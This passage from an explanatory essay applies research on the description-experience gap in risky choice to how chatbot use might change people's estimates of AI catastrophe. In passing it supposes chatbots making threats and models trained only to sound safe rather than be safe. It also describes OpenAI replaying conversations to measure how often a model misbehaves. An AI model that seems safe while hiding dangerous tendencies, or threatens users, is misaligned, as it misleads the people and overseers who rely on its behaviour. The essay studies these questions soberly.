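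Comparing separate experiments is less reliable than comparing groups within one, but the difference between 77% and roughly a quarter is large. Everyone in both experiments knew about the 1 in 1,000 chance, but those who had watched the risky button pay 13 cents fifty times found it far more attractive than those who had only read that it would. Watching was apparently enough to make the button more attractive, since the outcomes didn't affect the watchers' earnings.

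The fourth experiment also suggests that an early warning is more effective than a later one only if people have a decision to make when they receive it. If so, a text that someone reads years before facing any relevant choice may be no more effective for having come first. With 60 participants, though, Barron and colleagues could easily have missed a modest effect of timing.

In these experiments, the risky button paid about 11.5 cents per press on average and the safe one paid 10 cents, so choosing the risky button was not a mistake. The results show that experience changes how much people respond to a warning, but not that people who read the warning late were wrong to respond less.

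Sales of medicines show a similar pattern. In 1995 the US Food and Drug Administration ordered its strongest type of warning for cisapride, a stomach drug. Barron and colleagues cite a study in which use then fell by 17% among first-time users and rose by 2% among repeat users. Repeat users may have carried on because they had taken the drug safely, but they may also have needed it more.

### Descriptions that contradict experience

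*Effects of feedback and complexity on repeated decisions from description* (Lejarraga and Gonzalez, 2011) compared people who had only a description, only feedback on their choices, or both. Those with both chose much like those with only feedback, as if they gave rare events too little weight. Lejarraga and Gonzalez concluded that people neglect a description once they can see outcomes.

In their experiment, however, the description and the feedback contained the same information, as Weiss-Cohen, Konstantinidis and colleagues (2016) point out in *Incorporating conflicting descriptions into decisions from experience*. If a label gives an 80% chance and the outcomes also show 80%, someone who uses the label and someone who ignores it may make the same choices. To tell them apart, a researcher has to use a label that doesn't match the outcomes.

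Weiss-Cohen and colleagues did this with 172 people online, most of whom chose 100 times between a certain 2 points and a gamble on 5 points. The gamble won either 80% or 20% of the time. Some people saw a label with the correct percentage, some saw a label with the wrong one, and some saw no label. When the gamble won 20% of the time, people with the correct label took it in 21% of the last 20 rounds, and people with the wrong label took it in 31%. When it won 80% of the time, the figures were 94% with the correct label and 80% with the wrong one. So the false labels still had some influence after more than 80 rounds of contrary evidence, but most people followed what they had seen.

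The researchers then tested how wrong a label could be before people disregarded it. In this test, 240 people chose between a guaranteed 2 points and a gamble that paid 4 points exactly half the time, so the two options were equal on average.

| Label on the gamble | Share choosing it in the last 20 rounds |
|---|---|
| No label | 50% |
| 1% chance of winning | 41% |
| 25% | 33% |
| 50% (correct) | 48% |
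| 75% | 57% |
| 99% | 52% |

Labels of 25% and 75% moved people's choices more than labels of 1% and 99%. People who see a gamble win about half the time can tell that "1%" is false, but "25%" might be true if they have been lucky. A text that moderately contradicts people's experience may therefore influence them more than one that strongly contradicts it.

After the last round, Weiss-Cohen and colleagues removed the labels and asked people how often the gamble had paid. Everyone had seen it pay half the time, but people who had seen higher labels gave higher estimates. This shows that a description can change what people believe they have experienced. It is also one of the few results in this research based on a number that people state.

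To measure the influence of each source, the researchers fitted a model in which people value an option by averaging what they have read and what they have seen:

value = ξ × *D* + (1 − ξ) × *E*

*D* is the value according to the description, *E* is the value according to experience, and ξ is the weight on the description, between 0 and 1. With a single weight for all rounds and all experiments, the best estimate of ξ was 0.23. In a simplified example, a gamble on 5 points is described as having an 80% chance of winning but wins only 20% of the time. Its described value is 4 points and its experienced value is 1, so the combined value is 0.23 × 4 + 0.77 × 1, or about 1.7. This is below the certain 2 points, so people should mostly refuse the gamble. Some still take it because the combined value is much closer to 2 than the experienced value is.

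A model in which the weight on the description changed over time fitted slightly better. The weight started at 1, because people have only the description before the first round, and then settled between 0.15 and 0.30, depending on how plausible the description was. Models that gave the description no weight fitted clearly worse, which is evidence that people don't ignore it.

Two features of the design limit how far these weights generalize. The labels stayed on the buttons throughout, which probably sustained their influence. But the instructions told participants that the frequencies they experienced might differ from the labels, which gave them a reason to trust the labels less. People who read a warning once, from a source they trust, might weight it quite differently.

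The labels were also very simple. According to Hertwig and Wulff, descriptions have less influence on people with experience when the task, and therefore its description, becomes too complex. Repeating an assertion makes people more confident in it, whether or not it is true, but people respond less to warning labels that they see all the time.

### Feedback when the odds stay in view

People who can read the exact odds still change their choices when they start to see outcomes. In *From Anomalies to Forecasts*, Erev, Ert and colleagues had people make the same choice 25 times, first five times without feedback and then 20 times with feedback on both options. When the options were 3 points for certain or an 80% chance of 4, people chose the gamble 42% of the time before feedback and 65% of the time in the last five rounds, even though the description was correct and had not changed.

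In another of their problems, people chose between losing 1 point for certain and a 5% chance of losing 20, which are equal on average. This resembles the choice between a certain loss of 3 and a 10% chance of losing 32. By the last five rounds, people chose the gamble 64% of the time. When the choice was between a certain gain of 1 point and a rare prize of 20, they chose the gamble only 29% of the time. People could see the true probability but still chose as if the rare event mattered less than it should.

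*From Anomalies to Forecasts* covers 14 known ways people fail to choose the option with the best average outcome. Ten come from research on choices without feedback and four from research on repeated choices with feedback. In their review of the results, Hertwig and Wulff write that a few rounds of feedback eliminated or reversed most of the patterns known from described choices.

Erev and colleagues explain this partly by regret. When people get feedback, they try harder to avoid finding out that the other option would have paid more. The gamble, a 5% chance of losing 20, turns out better than the certain loss of 1 in 95% of rounds. Someone who wants to be right in most rounds will therefore take the gamble every time, even though both options lose 1 per round on average.

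People who can see the odds may not be learning from the outcomes at all. *Feedback-induced attitudinal changes in risk preferences* (Nasioulas, Potier and colleagues, 2026) reports seven experiments with 540 people, in which the odds were always on display. In the six online experiments, people faced each problem ten times in a row, with or without feedback. Feedback made them take more risks but did not make them choose the better option more often.

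In the first experiment, people didn't know whether they would get feedback until the first round was over, and their choices diverged from the second round on, which could have been very fast learning. In the second experiment, the researchers told people beforehand, and the difference appeared in the first round, before anyone had seen an outcome. Nasioulas and colleagues conclude that expecting feedback changes people's attitude to risk. They think people gamble out of curiosity when the screen shows only the chosen option's result, and to avoid regret when it shows both results.

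Some of what looks like experience overruling a description may therefore come from people knowing they will see the results of their choices. The online experiments used only gains, with no probability below 10%, so they provide little evidence about rare disasters. Expecting feedback can't explain why late warnings worked less well than early ones, since both groups in the warning experiments received feedback from the first press onward.

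In other choices, neither source prevails. Tiede and colleagues described one option to people and let them sample the other, as when a patient compares a familiar medicine with a new one described in a leaflet. How people had learned about an option did not affect whether they favoured it. The prospect-theory weights were the same for both options, although they differed between people who only read descriptions and people who only sampled. Tiede and colleagues suggest that people put both options into a common form to compare them. If they are right, experience does not generally outweigh text, and may do so only when both concern the same option.

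### Climate, volcanoes and floods

The psychologist Elke Weber's work on long-term risks suggests one reason people might respond less to described dangers. According to Weiss-Cohen and colleagues' summary of her 2006 paper, personal experience provokes strong emotions, while statistics lead people to consider a matter with more detachment. On this account, someone could accept every figure in a report on global warming and still not feel alarmed. Hertwig and Wulff suggest that early climate warnings may have had little effect because people kept having ordinary, safe years, much like the students who had pressed the risky button 50 times before they read the warning. The two explanations are compatible, and both imply that people should become more worried once they experience the effects of warming themselves.

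Evidence is mixed on whether experiencing a hazard changes people's beliefs and behavior. Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The As-If Machine*, cite research in which people who had lived through extreme weather reported a stronger belief in climate change. But Olschewski and colleagues point out that such experiences often fail to change what people do. They attribute this to prior beliefs, including political ones, which shape how people explain an event. They cite a 2019 study by Ogunbode and colleagues in which floods affected people's responses to climate change only if they believed climate change had caused the flood.

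A gambler who loses 32 points in a laboratory task knows which button caused the loss, but a flood victim has to decide whether the flood was a sign of a changing climate, a bad drain or an unlucky year. Rising temperatures are also hard to notice against the ordinary variation between years, and the consequences of today's decisions may take decades to appear. Existing beliefs can therefore influence people's conclusions much more than they can in the laboratory. This also makes the surveys hard to interpret, because someone who already worries about climate change is more likely to blame it for a flood.

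People living with other natural hazards often have a long record of safety. Nearly 800,000 people live in the zone most at risk from Mount Vesuvius, which last erupted in 1944, and many ignore warnings from volcanologists and offers of money to leave. Hertwig and Wulff illustrate the residents' position with Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the chance of another safe day after *n* safe days at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). For someone who has lived there for 20 years, that chance is above 99.9%.

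The same rule is less comforting over a year. The chance that the next 365 days will all be safe is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 366), or about 95%, which leaves about a 5% chance of an eruption. The rule uses no information about volcanoes, so neither figure is a real forecast. But the two figures show how a resident who thinks one day at a time can feel almost certain of safety while the same record is consistent with a serious risk.

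Experience of a disaster can fade too, even for a whole community. Václav Fanta and colleagues studied 1,300 settlements and their history of major floods. People moved to safer ground after a flood, but the second generation moved back towards the river. By then, many of those deciding where to build would have known about the flood only from other people.

These cases concern behaviour, and people who judge a volcano's danger correctly may still stay near it because of work or family. In a 2001 survey described by Barron and colleagues, Halpern-Felsher and colleagues asked people directly about probabilities. People with more experience of a risky behaviour thought it less likely to end badly. For example, people who had drunk alcohol gave a lower probability of a car accident from drinking than people who never had. Safe experience may have lowered the drinkers' estimates, but people who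 already thought the risk was low may also have been more willing to drink.

### Simulated and imagined experience

If experience has effects that text lacks, people who communicate risks could try to simulate some of it. Hertwig and Wulff describe a tool by Kaufmann and colleagues that let students at a German university draw possible returns from a risky fund one at a time, while a chart of the results built up on the screen. Students who used the tool took more risk than students who read a description, putting more of their money into the fund, but they also estimated the chance of a loss more accurately.

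Simulation can also give people a sense of probabilities too small to learn from ordinary life. In another example from Hertwig and Wulff, people rolled dice to learn the odds of winning South Africa's national lottery, which are about the same as rolling nine sixes with nine dice (1 in 6<sup>9</sup>, or roughly 1 in 10 million). Anyone who tries it for a few minutes will see how unlikely they are to win. Both simulations depend on someone knowing the true odds and building them into the tool.

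Ashkinaze and colleagues built a system for risks whose odds are unknown. It uses language models to help people write a story about their own lives after a policy has failed. A participant first answers questions about their circumstances. The system then writes an opening based on the answers, predicts how the failure would affect the participant, and suggests the next few words whenever they pause. Participants can accept a suggestion or write something else. The system contributed mostly concrete details, while the participants added the first-person view and the emotions.

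The first experiment had 1,007 participants and concerned cuts to science funding. People in the main group spent about six minutes on a story in which they had to wait 14 months to see a medical specialist because the government had cut grants for training specialists. A second group read an expert-written story about a girl whose cancer was cured by a new therapy. A third group used the same writing system on an unrelated subject, such as meeting a celebrity. The second experiment had 894 participants and the same three groups, but concerned a cyberattack on satellites.

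| Effect of the personal story, in standard deviations | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|
| How close the risk feels, compared with the expert story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| How close the risk feels, compared with unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Support for the policy, compared with the expert story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Support for the policy, compared with unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

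An effect of 0.36 standard deviations means that a typical person who wrote a personal story felt closer to the risk than about 64% of those who read the expert story, if the answers follow a bell curve. The effect was nearly the same size for two very different subjects. It came mainly from people who would otherwise have felt the issue had little to do with them.

The effect on policy views was much less consistent. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected larger changes for satellite security because it divides people less along political lines. But they measured attitudes with two questions in the science funding experiment and seven in the satellite experiment, so the subject may not fully explain the inconsistency. Prior knowledge also seems to have mattered. Among people who knew little about science funding, the personal story raised support by 0.32 standard deviations compared with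 the expert story. Among those who knew more, it had almost no effect.

The comparison with the expert story also varies both the event and the format. In the science experiment, one group wrote about a delayed appointment and the other read about a cure. A fairer test of personalization would give both groups the same event. The writers were still imagining their events, so their stories are closer to vivid description than to experience.

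Feeling close to a risk is also different from judging it likely. A commuter who has just written about a morning without satellite navigation may see how an attack would affect them and still think one improbable. Neither main measure in these experiments is a stated probability, so the results can't show whether writing made people think an attack was more likely.

There is some older evidence that imagining an event can make it seem more likely. In 1982 Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter asked people to imagine various events happening to them, including being arrested for armed robbery. According to Hertwig and Wulff, they then judged the events more likely, although they had learned nothing new about how often the events happen.

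## How a chatbot session differs from a choice task

Someone who tries out a new AI model and then estimates the risk of catastrophe is in a similar position to a participant in a laboratory choice task. Both see a series of outputs, one at a time, and form a view of a risk. But the two situations differ in at least six ways.

| | Laboratory task | Chatbot session |
|---|---|---|
| What people observe | Outcomes of the gamble they will later take or refuse | A model's answers, never a catastrophe |
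| Stability | The odds stay the same | Each new model behaves differently |
| Feedback | People see a loss and carry on | Nobody would survive an extinction to learn from it |
| Text | Usually gives the correct probabilities | Offers disputed arguments and conflicting numbers |
| Control | People pick a button and chance picks the outcome | Users write the prompts and developers shape the answers |
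| What researchers measure | A choice | A stated probability |

### What a chat can show

In the sampling paradigm, each draw comes from the same distribution that will later determine the person's pay. If a gamble has a 10% chance of losing 32 points, seven draws of zero are weak evidence about that loss, and someone who kept sampling would eventually see it. A chatbot user will never see an AI catastrophe in a chat, even after a thousand of them, but will learn what a model can do and how it behaves, such as whether it can repair a broken program or will admit a mistake. To estimate the probability of extinction, the user also needs views on how fast models will improve and whether more capable ones would be safe.

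Hertwig and colleagues wrote in 2018 that learning from experience depends on how well the setting where people learn matches the setting where they have to act. In a money gamble, the two settings are identical. A chatbot user, however, learns from a current model that answers questions, while most written arguments about AI risk concern far more capable systems. Olschewski and colleagues say that the transfer of experience between similar environments still needs research, and suggest that it may depend on how similar people think the environments are. A user who sees the chatbot as an early version of a dangerous system may therefore learn something different from one who sees it as a better search engine.

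For the same reason, a user learns less about the risk of an AI catastrophe from a harmless chat than a doctor learns about the risk of seizures from a vaccination without one. Most of today's chats would probably be harmless even if a future system were going to cause a catastrophe.

The odds in a laboratory choice task also stay fixed, so an early draw is as informative as a late one. But developers replace their models often, so a user's experience with an old model may be a poor guide to the new one. Giving more weight to recent outcomes is a mistake when the odds are fixed, but Olschewski and colleagues point out that it can help people adapt when conditions change. A chatbot user who gives less weight to what they saw two years ago may therefore be reasoning well.

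The risk may also change over time. Hertwig and Wulff give the example of smoking, where nearly everyone has the same reassuring experience for the first years, and the risk of dying from lung cancer rises steeply only later. If the danger from AI grows with its capabilities, as many writers on AI risk argue, today's users could be in a similar early period, and they can't tell from their experience so far whether they are.

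A participant who loses 32 points in a choice task sees the loss and can take it into account in the next round. Nobody could do this after human extinction, so every record people can consult will be free of it, however high the risk has been. Survivors could learn from a smaller disaster, but laboratory research offers limited guidance on how they would respond. An AI catastrophe would be both rare and extreme, and Mason, Ludvig and colleagues write in *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice* that earlier experiments on learning from experience had studied rarity and extremity only separately.

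### Authors, users and developers

In a laboratory choice task, people who read a description of a gamble usually get the correct probability and have little reason to doubt it. People who read about AI risk find long arguments that they might reject at any step, and experts whose estimates conflict. They have to decide whom to believe before they can give weight to any estimate.

Authors also have their own aims. Hertwig and colleagues mention a toothpaste advertisement that said 80% of dentists recommended the brand without saying that each dentist could recommend several. Readers may suspect a company that sells AI, or a group that campaigns against it, of similar omissions. Olschewski and colleagues note that experiments on decisions from experience have rarely varied the reliability of information, and that people may distrust a description just because someone else supplied it. So if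 a chat changes someone's mind after years of reading, it may be because they never trusted what they had read. The standard experiments, in which the text is correct, were not designed to detect such distrust.

A chatbot user also has more influence over what they see than a laboratory participant does. In the sampling paradigm, people choose which button to press but can't affect the outcome it produces. A user who asks for recipes and a user who asks the model to play a hostile machine will get very different impressions of the same system. People who already worry about AI may be more likely to look for disturbing answers, in which case their worry would partly explain their experience.

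Developers influence the sample too, because they train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests and to avoid alarming output. In a laboratory choice task, this would be like an experimenter removing some of the losses before participants could see them. An ordinary user can't tell from a calm conversation whether the training has made the model safer or only made it sound safer.

Other people's conversations are likely biased in the opposite direction. Olschewski and colleagues cite evidence that people are more likely to pass on extreme events than ordinary ones. Someone who knows a chatbot mainly from screenshots on social media may therefore see far more strange behaviour than someone who uses it every day at work.

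### People who overestimate a risk and still take it

*Experience and rationality under risk* points out that the original studies of the gap mainly reported changes in how often people chose an option. A catastrophe estimate, by contrast, is a number that someone states. This difference would matter less if people's choices followed directly from the probabilities they state. Craig Fox and Amos Tversky proposed such a link in their 1998 two-stage model, in which a person first judges how likely an event is and then gives that judgement a decision weight according to prospect theory. If the model held for experienced risks, people who choose as if a rare event hardly mattered should also say that it is very unlikely.

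In *The coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events*, Barron and Yechiam (2009) compared people's choices about a rare loss with their estimates of its probability. They asked 24 students at the Technion to choose 100 times between a certain loss of 3 points and a 15% chance of losing 20, which are equal on average. The screen showed the results of both options after every choice. In the second half, the students also estimated the chance that the loss of 20 would come up in the next round.

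On average, the students estimated the chance of the loss at 27%, although they had seen it in only about 16% of rounds. If the chance were 27%, the gamble would lose an average of 5.4 points per round, and the certain loss of 3 would be much better. Yet the students took the gamble in 80% of these rounds. Fifteen of the 24 students both overestimated the risk and gambled, so the averages don't just reflect one group that overestimated and another that gambled.

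The same thing happened with a rare prize in another experiment, where 20 students chose between 2.7 points for certain and a 15% chance of 18 points. All of them overestimated the chance of the prize, and their average estimate was 21%. At that chance, the gamble would be worth almost 3.8 points, but every student usually refused it, and overall they took it only 23% of the time.

Estimates and choices can move in opposite directions. Students in the first experiment put the chance of a loss of 20 at 18% right after such a loss and at 28% after a round without one. If they had acted on these estimates, they would have gambled more after a loss, but over the whole session they gambled less, in 56% of rounds after a loss and 77% of other rounds. The difference was smaller in the second half (74% and 81%), when they were giving estimates.

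Barron and Yechiam found a similar conflict outside the laboratory. In the summer of 2002 they surveyed 85 Israeli students about a period in which suicide bombers had attacked on 71 of 700 days. One group, chosen at random, rated from 1 to 5 how cautious they had been on different days, and the other rated how likely an attack had been on the same scale.

| | After a day without an attack | After a day with a fatal attack |
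|---|---|---|
| Caution | 2.58 | 3.56 |
| Chance of another attack | 3.52 | 2.21 |

The students who were asked about the chances said another attack was less likely after a fatal one, but a researcher who knew only about the students' caution would have concluded the opposite. The survey relied on memory, and different students answered the two sets of questions. But random assignment makes it unlikely that the groups differed enough to produce such a large conflict.

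### Why estimates and choices diverge

Barron and Yechiam attribute the conflict between people's estimates and their choices to two separate processes. People overestimate the probability of rare events because those events stand out in memory and because errors tend to push small probabilities upwards, but they base their choices on only a few past rounds.

In *Simultaneous Underweighting and Overestimation of Rare Events*, Szollosi, Liang and colleagues (2019) repeated the task in three experiments with 412 people in Australia. They found the same group averages but thought that people were more consistent than the averages suggested. Most participants seemed to believe that the losses followed a pattern, with a loss being unlikely just after another one and more likely as the harmless rounds went on. In the two larger experiments, 77% of participants changed their estimates in this way,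 although the odds were fixed.

A person with this belief can make choices that fit their estimates in every round, even if their average estimate seems too high for how often they gamble. The gamble is better than a certain loss of 3 whenever the chance of losing 20 is below 15%. Suppose someone puts that chance at 10% in seven rounds out of ten and at 60% in the other three. It makes sense for them to gamble in those seven rounds, or 70% of the time, although their average estimate is 25%. In line with this account, 83% of participants gambled less often when their own estimates were higher.

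At the end of these experiments, participants also recalled how many times they had seen the loss. Their average answer was about 15, and the true number was 18. They remembered the past frequency fairly well, even though they had greatly overestimated the chance of a loss in the next round. So even for a simple gamble, their estimates depended on whether the researchers asked about past losses or the next round.

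Camilleri and Newell (2009), in *The role of representation in experience-based choice*, looked for the link between estimates and choices in the sampling paradigm. Each of their 80 students read four problems and sampled four others, with the samples kept close to the true probabilities. The students gave some estimates as percentages and others by filling a grid with the right density of symbols. Their percentage estimates were off by an average of only about 3 points after sampling and about 1 point after reading.

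Even so, the two formats produced a gap of 14 percentage points in choices. Once the researchers accounted for the format and the outcomes each student had seen, the estimates did not help predict what students chose. A gap also appeared in the decisions where both the sample and the estimate were nearly correct, although only 28 of those decisions came from samplers, too few for a proper test. Camilleri and Newell suggest that people who sample may not use probabilities at all when they choose, which fits the natural-mean heuristic.

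Fox and Hadar predicted choices from students' estimates, but those estimates matched the samples so closely that either could have produced the same predictions. In one of Barron and Yechiam's experiments, students who thought the bad outcome was more likely took the gamble less often (a correlation of −0.48). Estimates and choices are therefore related, but someone's choices are a poor guide to the estimate they would give.

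Asking for a probability can also change how people think about an event. *The J/DM Separation Paradox and the Reliance on the Small Samples Hypothesis* (2023) argues that researchers who study judgement separately from choice have to mention the rare event, and that mentioning it gives it more weight. Someone who has seen only zeros from a button may never consider a loss of 20 until an experimenter asks how likely it is. A survey about AI catastrophe has the same problem, because the question describes the catastrophe. Even a respondent who has used chatbots every day and read nothing about their dangers would answer partly from that description.

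Choices also give less information than stated numbers. As Olschewski and colleagues explain, choices show which option a person prefers but not how much they value each one. Someone who prefers a 10% chance of losing 32 to a certain loss of 3 makes the same choice whether they treat that chance as 9% or as zero. Outside the laboratory, people's choices also depend on what they hope to gain. Barron and Yechiam cite a survey in which Americans put a smoker's chance of lung cancer at 38%, when the true figure was between 6% and 13%, but smokers considered the pleasure worth the risk.

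A person could use a chatbot all day and still give a high catastrophe estimate, and the research on choices would not show that either the use or the estimate was a mistake. Even if experience leads people to act as if a rare harm hardly matters, it may not lower the probability they state. The overestimation in these experiments also does not show that chatbot users will state too high a probability, because the participants had repeatedly seen the event they were judging.

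### The case for extending the gap

Psychologists have never confined the distinction between description and experience to gambles, which is the best argument for applying it to AI risk. Hertwig and Wulff list differences between the two in causal reasoning, people's confidence in their answers, medical judgements and decisions, and categorisation. Ludvig and Spetch (2011), in *Of Black Swans and Tossed Coins*, found a gap even without rare events, when the risky option had two equally likely outcomes. People who learned from experience took more risks with gains than with losses, the reverse of the usual pattern in described choices.

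Some of these studies measured stated judgements. Hertwig and colleagues describe work by Bob Rehder and Michael Waldmann, who taught some people about causes through verbal descriptions and others through samples of data. People who read the descriptions departed further from the correct reasoning, while those who saw the data estimated probabilities fairly well. A 2011 study by Robin Hogarth and Emre Soyer also found that people solved well-known probability problems better after learning from experience. Whether people learn from description or experience can therefore affect their judgements as well as their choices, which removes one objection to the comparison with AI risk.

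But experience does not affect stated judgements in a consistent direction. In *Self‐truncated sampling produces more moderate covariation judgment*, people judged whether two things tend to occur together. Those who decided when to stop sampling gave less extreme judgements than those who read a summary of the frequencies. If the same were true of AI risk, hands-on use might make people's views more moderate, whether they began very worried or not worried at all.

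Trials in medical training offer a more direct comparison because they measured estimates of real harms. *Educating Pharmacists on the Risks of Strong Opioids* reports a randomized trial in which 150 pharmacists read a table of benefits and harms and another 150 used an interactive simulation. Both groups' estimates improved, but the pharmacists who read the table were more often accurate. *Educating physicians on strong opioids by descriptive versus simulated-experience formats* reports a similar trial with 300 general practitioners, in which the two methods worked about equally well. For example, 45% of those who read the table and 47% of those who used the simulation correctly estimated the risk of misuse or addiction. A simulation differs from treating patients, but neither trial suggests that experience generally changes a stated probability more than text does.

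Hertwig and Wulff caution that not all the gaps they list involve overweighting or underweighting of rare events. Someone who extends the gap to every difference between reading and experience can include chatbots, but the finding about rare events then no longer supports a specific prediction. They can reasonably expect using AI and reading about it to affect people differently, but they can't predict which will have more influence or whether it will raise or lower people's estimates of AI risk.

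Olschewski and colleagues make a more limited case for using laboratory findings. They think controlled experiments remain valuable because many real decisions also involve searching for information, evaluating it and acting. Attention, memory and learning matter in both settings. For example, people tend to remember extreme outcomes, so a chatbot user might remember one disturbing answer long after forgetting hundreds of useful ones.

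Olschewski and colleagues consider investment one of the closest real-world parallels to the laboratory task. They cite experiments with real stock-market data in which people's decisions depended more on the returns they had experienced than on those they had read about. Investors get plenty of numerical feedback on the quantity they care about. Chatbot users get words instead, and need a theory of AI to connect those words to a catastrophe. Olschewski and colleagues also suggest that when people judge the risk of nuclear power, they may recall general knowledge about nuclear technology more readily than any personal experience. Someone estimating the risk of an AI catastrophe might likewise recall general knowledge about AI more readily than their own experience with a chatbot, even if they had used one that morning.

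Experience can affect what people state as well as what they choose, which partly answers the measurement objection to extending the gap. The objection about text is also weakened because the causal studies used verbal descriptions, although these were correct and undisputed. The objection about stability may be weaker than it seems too, since participants in Szollosi and colleagues' experiments acted as if fixed odds were changing, much as they might with a source that really does change. But this finding doesn't show how to apply experience of one model to the next.

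There are still objections about what people observe, the lack of feedback after an extinction, and the influence of users and developers on the sample. The causal learners saw data on the relationships they had to judge, and the pharmacists' simulation covered the harms they later estimated. Chatbot users have no comparable sample of AI catastrophes.

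## What the research predicts for chatbot users

Predictions about chatbot users depend on what each chat is treated as a sample of. If chats sample whether AI causes harm, nearly every one is a safe outcome. They could also sample what AI can do, or how often it does something rare and disturbing, such as making a threat. Each reading leads to a different prediction about whether using a chatbot should raise a person's estimate of the chance of catastrophe. All three predictions are inferences, because the experiments behind them were about other risks.

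### Chats as safe draws

Someone who has had 500 chats without a disaster is like a person who has pressed the gamble's button 500 times and seen only zeros. Five hundred chats is about three times the average in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), for which 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan donated their complete ChatGPT histories. They had 202,590 conversations, or about 162 each.

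Laplace's rule of succession, which Hertwig and Wulff applied to Vesuvius, turns such a record into a probability. It is the oldest Bayesian account, after Bayes's own, of how to generalize from a run of identical observations, according to *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023). The rule assumes that a person starts by treating every possible rate of an event, from 0 to 100%, as equally likely. After *n* safe trials, it puts the chance of the event on the next trial at 1/(*n* + 2), as if the record also held two imaginary trials, one with the event and one without. Under this rule, the chance of disaster in the next chat is 50% for someone who has never used a chatbot, 8% after ten safe chats, 0.6% after 162 and 0.2% after 500.

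If people learn about AI risk in roughly this way, their worry should fall as they use chatbots, quickly at first and then more slowly, although nobody starts out believing that their first chat has an even chance of ending in disaster. The laboratory findings on rare events also suggest that worry should fall with use, as do the experiments in which safe experience made a later warning less effective. If so, using GPT-4 should have calmed people in 2023, but Carlsmith described the opposite.

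### Why a safe record is weak evidence

This inference is poor, though people may well make it. One problem is that the answer depends on what counts as a trial. Sevilla and Erdil (2022) imagine two seismologists in a region that has had no earthquakes for ten years in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*. One treats the decade as a single trial and puts the chance of another decade without an earthquake at 2/3. The other treats each year as a separate trial and gets 11/21, or about 52%.

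A chatbot user also has to choose what counts as a trial. Suppose the 500 safe chats involved six different models. If each chat is a trial, the chance of disaster in the next chat is 0.2%, but if each model is a trial, the chance of disaster from the next model is 1/8, or 12.5%. The length of the period matters too, as it did for the residents near Vesuvius. With each chat as a trial, the same 500 safe chats imply an almost even chance of disaster somewhere in the next 500.

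The rule gives these odd results because it assumes, before any evidence arrives, that very low rates are unlikely. Sevilla and Erdil warn that it performs badly when there is good reason to expect a long wait and the record is still short. After Laplace used the rule to calculate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, he added that someone who understands why it rises would be far more confident than the count of past sunrises suggests. The arguments for and against AI risk are also about how things work, and a count of safe chats doesn't reflect them.

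Users can interpret a safe record without Laplace's starting assumption. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company replays past conversations with a new model to see how often it misbehaves. In related work with public conversations, OpenAI calculated that a sample of 100,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one case of a given behaviour if its true rate is about 3 in 100,000. By the same arithmetic, a user with 500 safe chats can be fairly confident only that visible disasters occur in fewer than 6 chats in 1,000.

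A more basic problem is that a chat may not test the risk of catastrophe at all. How far an observation should change a belief depends on the likelihood ratio, which here is the probability of harmless chats if AI will cause a catastrophe, divided by their probability if it will not:

odds after the chats = odds before the chats × likelihood ratio

A chatbot user might put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5%. Even if a much more capable system is going to cause a catastrophe years from now, a request for a recipe today will almost certainly still produce a recipe. Harmless chats are then about equally probable whether or not the catastrophe is coming, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the estimate should stay at 5%, even after another 5,000 harmless chats.

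Safe chats would be better evidence if the danger were visible early. Suppose each chat today has a 1 in 1,000 chance of going visibly wrong if a catastrophe is coming, and no chance otherwise. The chance of 500 safe chats is then 0.999<sup>500</sup>, or 61%, if a catastrophe is coming, and 100% if none is. The likelihood ratio is 0.61, so a 5% estimate of the chance of catastrophe should fall to about 3%. A safe record should therefore reassure people only if they have reason to think the danger would already be visible.

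In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), Carlsmith thinks some risks could look fairly harmless until just before they do great damage, but he also expects some real-world clues. He criticizes a remark he overheard in 2018 from someone who would accept observations as grounds for concern but only theoretical arguments as grounds for comfort. If a threatening reply from a chatbot would raise a person's estimate of the risk, not getting one has to lower it.

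The reduction can be tiny, though. Suppose someone's risk estimate is 5%, and they think there is a 1% chance of getting a threatening reply this year and that one would raise their estimate to 10%. A year without such a reply should then lower their estimate to 4.95%.

### Competent answers and the expected power of AI

When a chatbot repairs a broken program, the user learns something about what AI can do. Competent answers like this are common with a good model, and nearly everyone sees them within a few chats, so the rare-events claim does not apply to them. Ludvig and Spetch found a gap with equally likely outcomes, but it was in people's willingness to gamble, so the finding does not show how competent answers affect beliefs about AI.

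Rare mistakes are a possible exception, and the only case in which missing a rare event might make people more worried about AI. If a model fails at 5% of tasks, about 60% of people who try ten tasks will see no failure and may think the model is more reliable than it is. This could make powerful AI seem closer and so raise their estimate of the chance of catastrophe, though this effect is speculative.

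Competent answers can raise a catastrophe estimate without any gap. Suppose a person thinks that very capable AI, if someone builds it, has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that there is no risk otherwise. Their overall estimate is:

catastrophe estimate = probability of very capable AI × conditional estimate

If a user thinks very capable AI has a 50% chance of arriving, and that catastrophe would have a 10% chance of following, their overall catastrophe estimate is 5%. A few impressive chats might raise the 50% to 80%, which would bring the overall estimate to 8%. If a disappointing model lowered the 50% to 30%, the overall estimate would fall to 3%. Evidence about capability alone can never raise it above 10%, even if the user becomes certain that very capable AI is coming, because such evidence doesn't change the estimate of how likely catastrophe would be once that AI arrived.

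Carlsmith illustrates the limit with an example he credits to the researcher Katja Grace. A person in a boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead and, if there is one, a 10% chance that it is big enough to kill them. They therefore put their chance of dying at 8%. If there is no waterfall, they will see a sign saying so one mile ahead. If they pass that point without seeing a sign, they know the waterfall exists, and their estimate should rise to 10% but no higher, because they have learned nothing about the waterfall's size.

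A larger change can happen, as it did in his own estimates. When he put the risk by 2070 at 5%, he also gave a 65% chance that someone would develop the relevant kind of AI by then. Together these imply a 7.7% risk if such AI is developed. Becoming certain that it was coming could therefore have raised his overall estimate only to 7.7%. Soon afterwards he more than doubled the 5%, so his estimate of the risk given such AI must have risen. He explains that when he imagined facing machines that outstripped humans in science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be "more than 8% scared". He made this change on reflection, well before GPT-4 came out.

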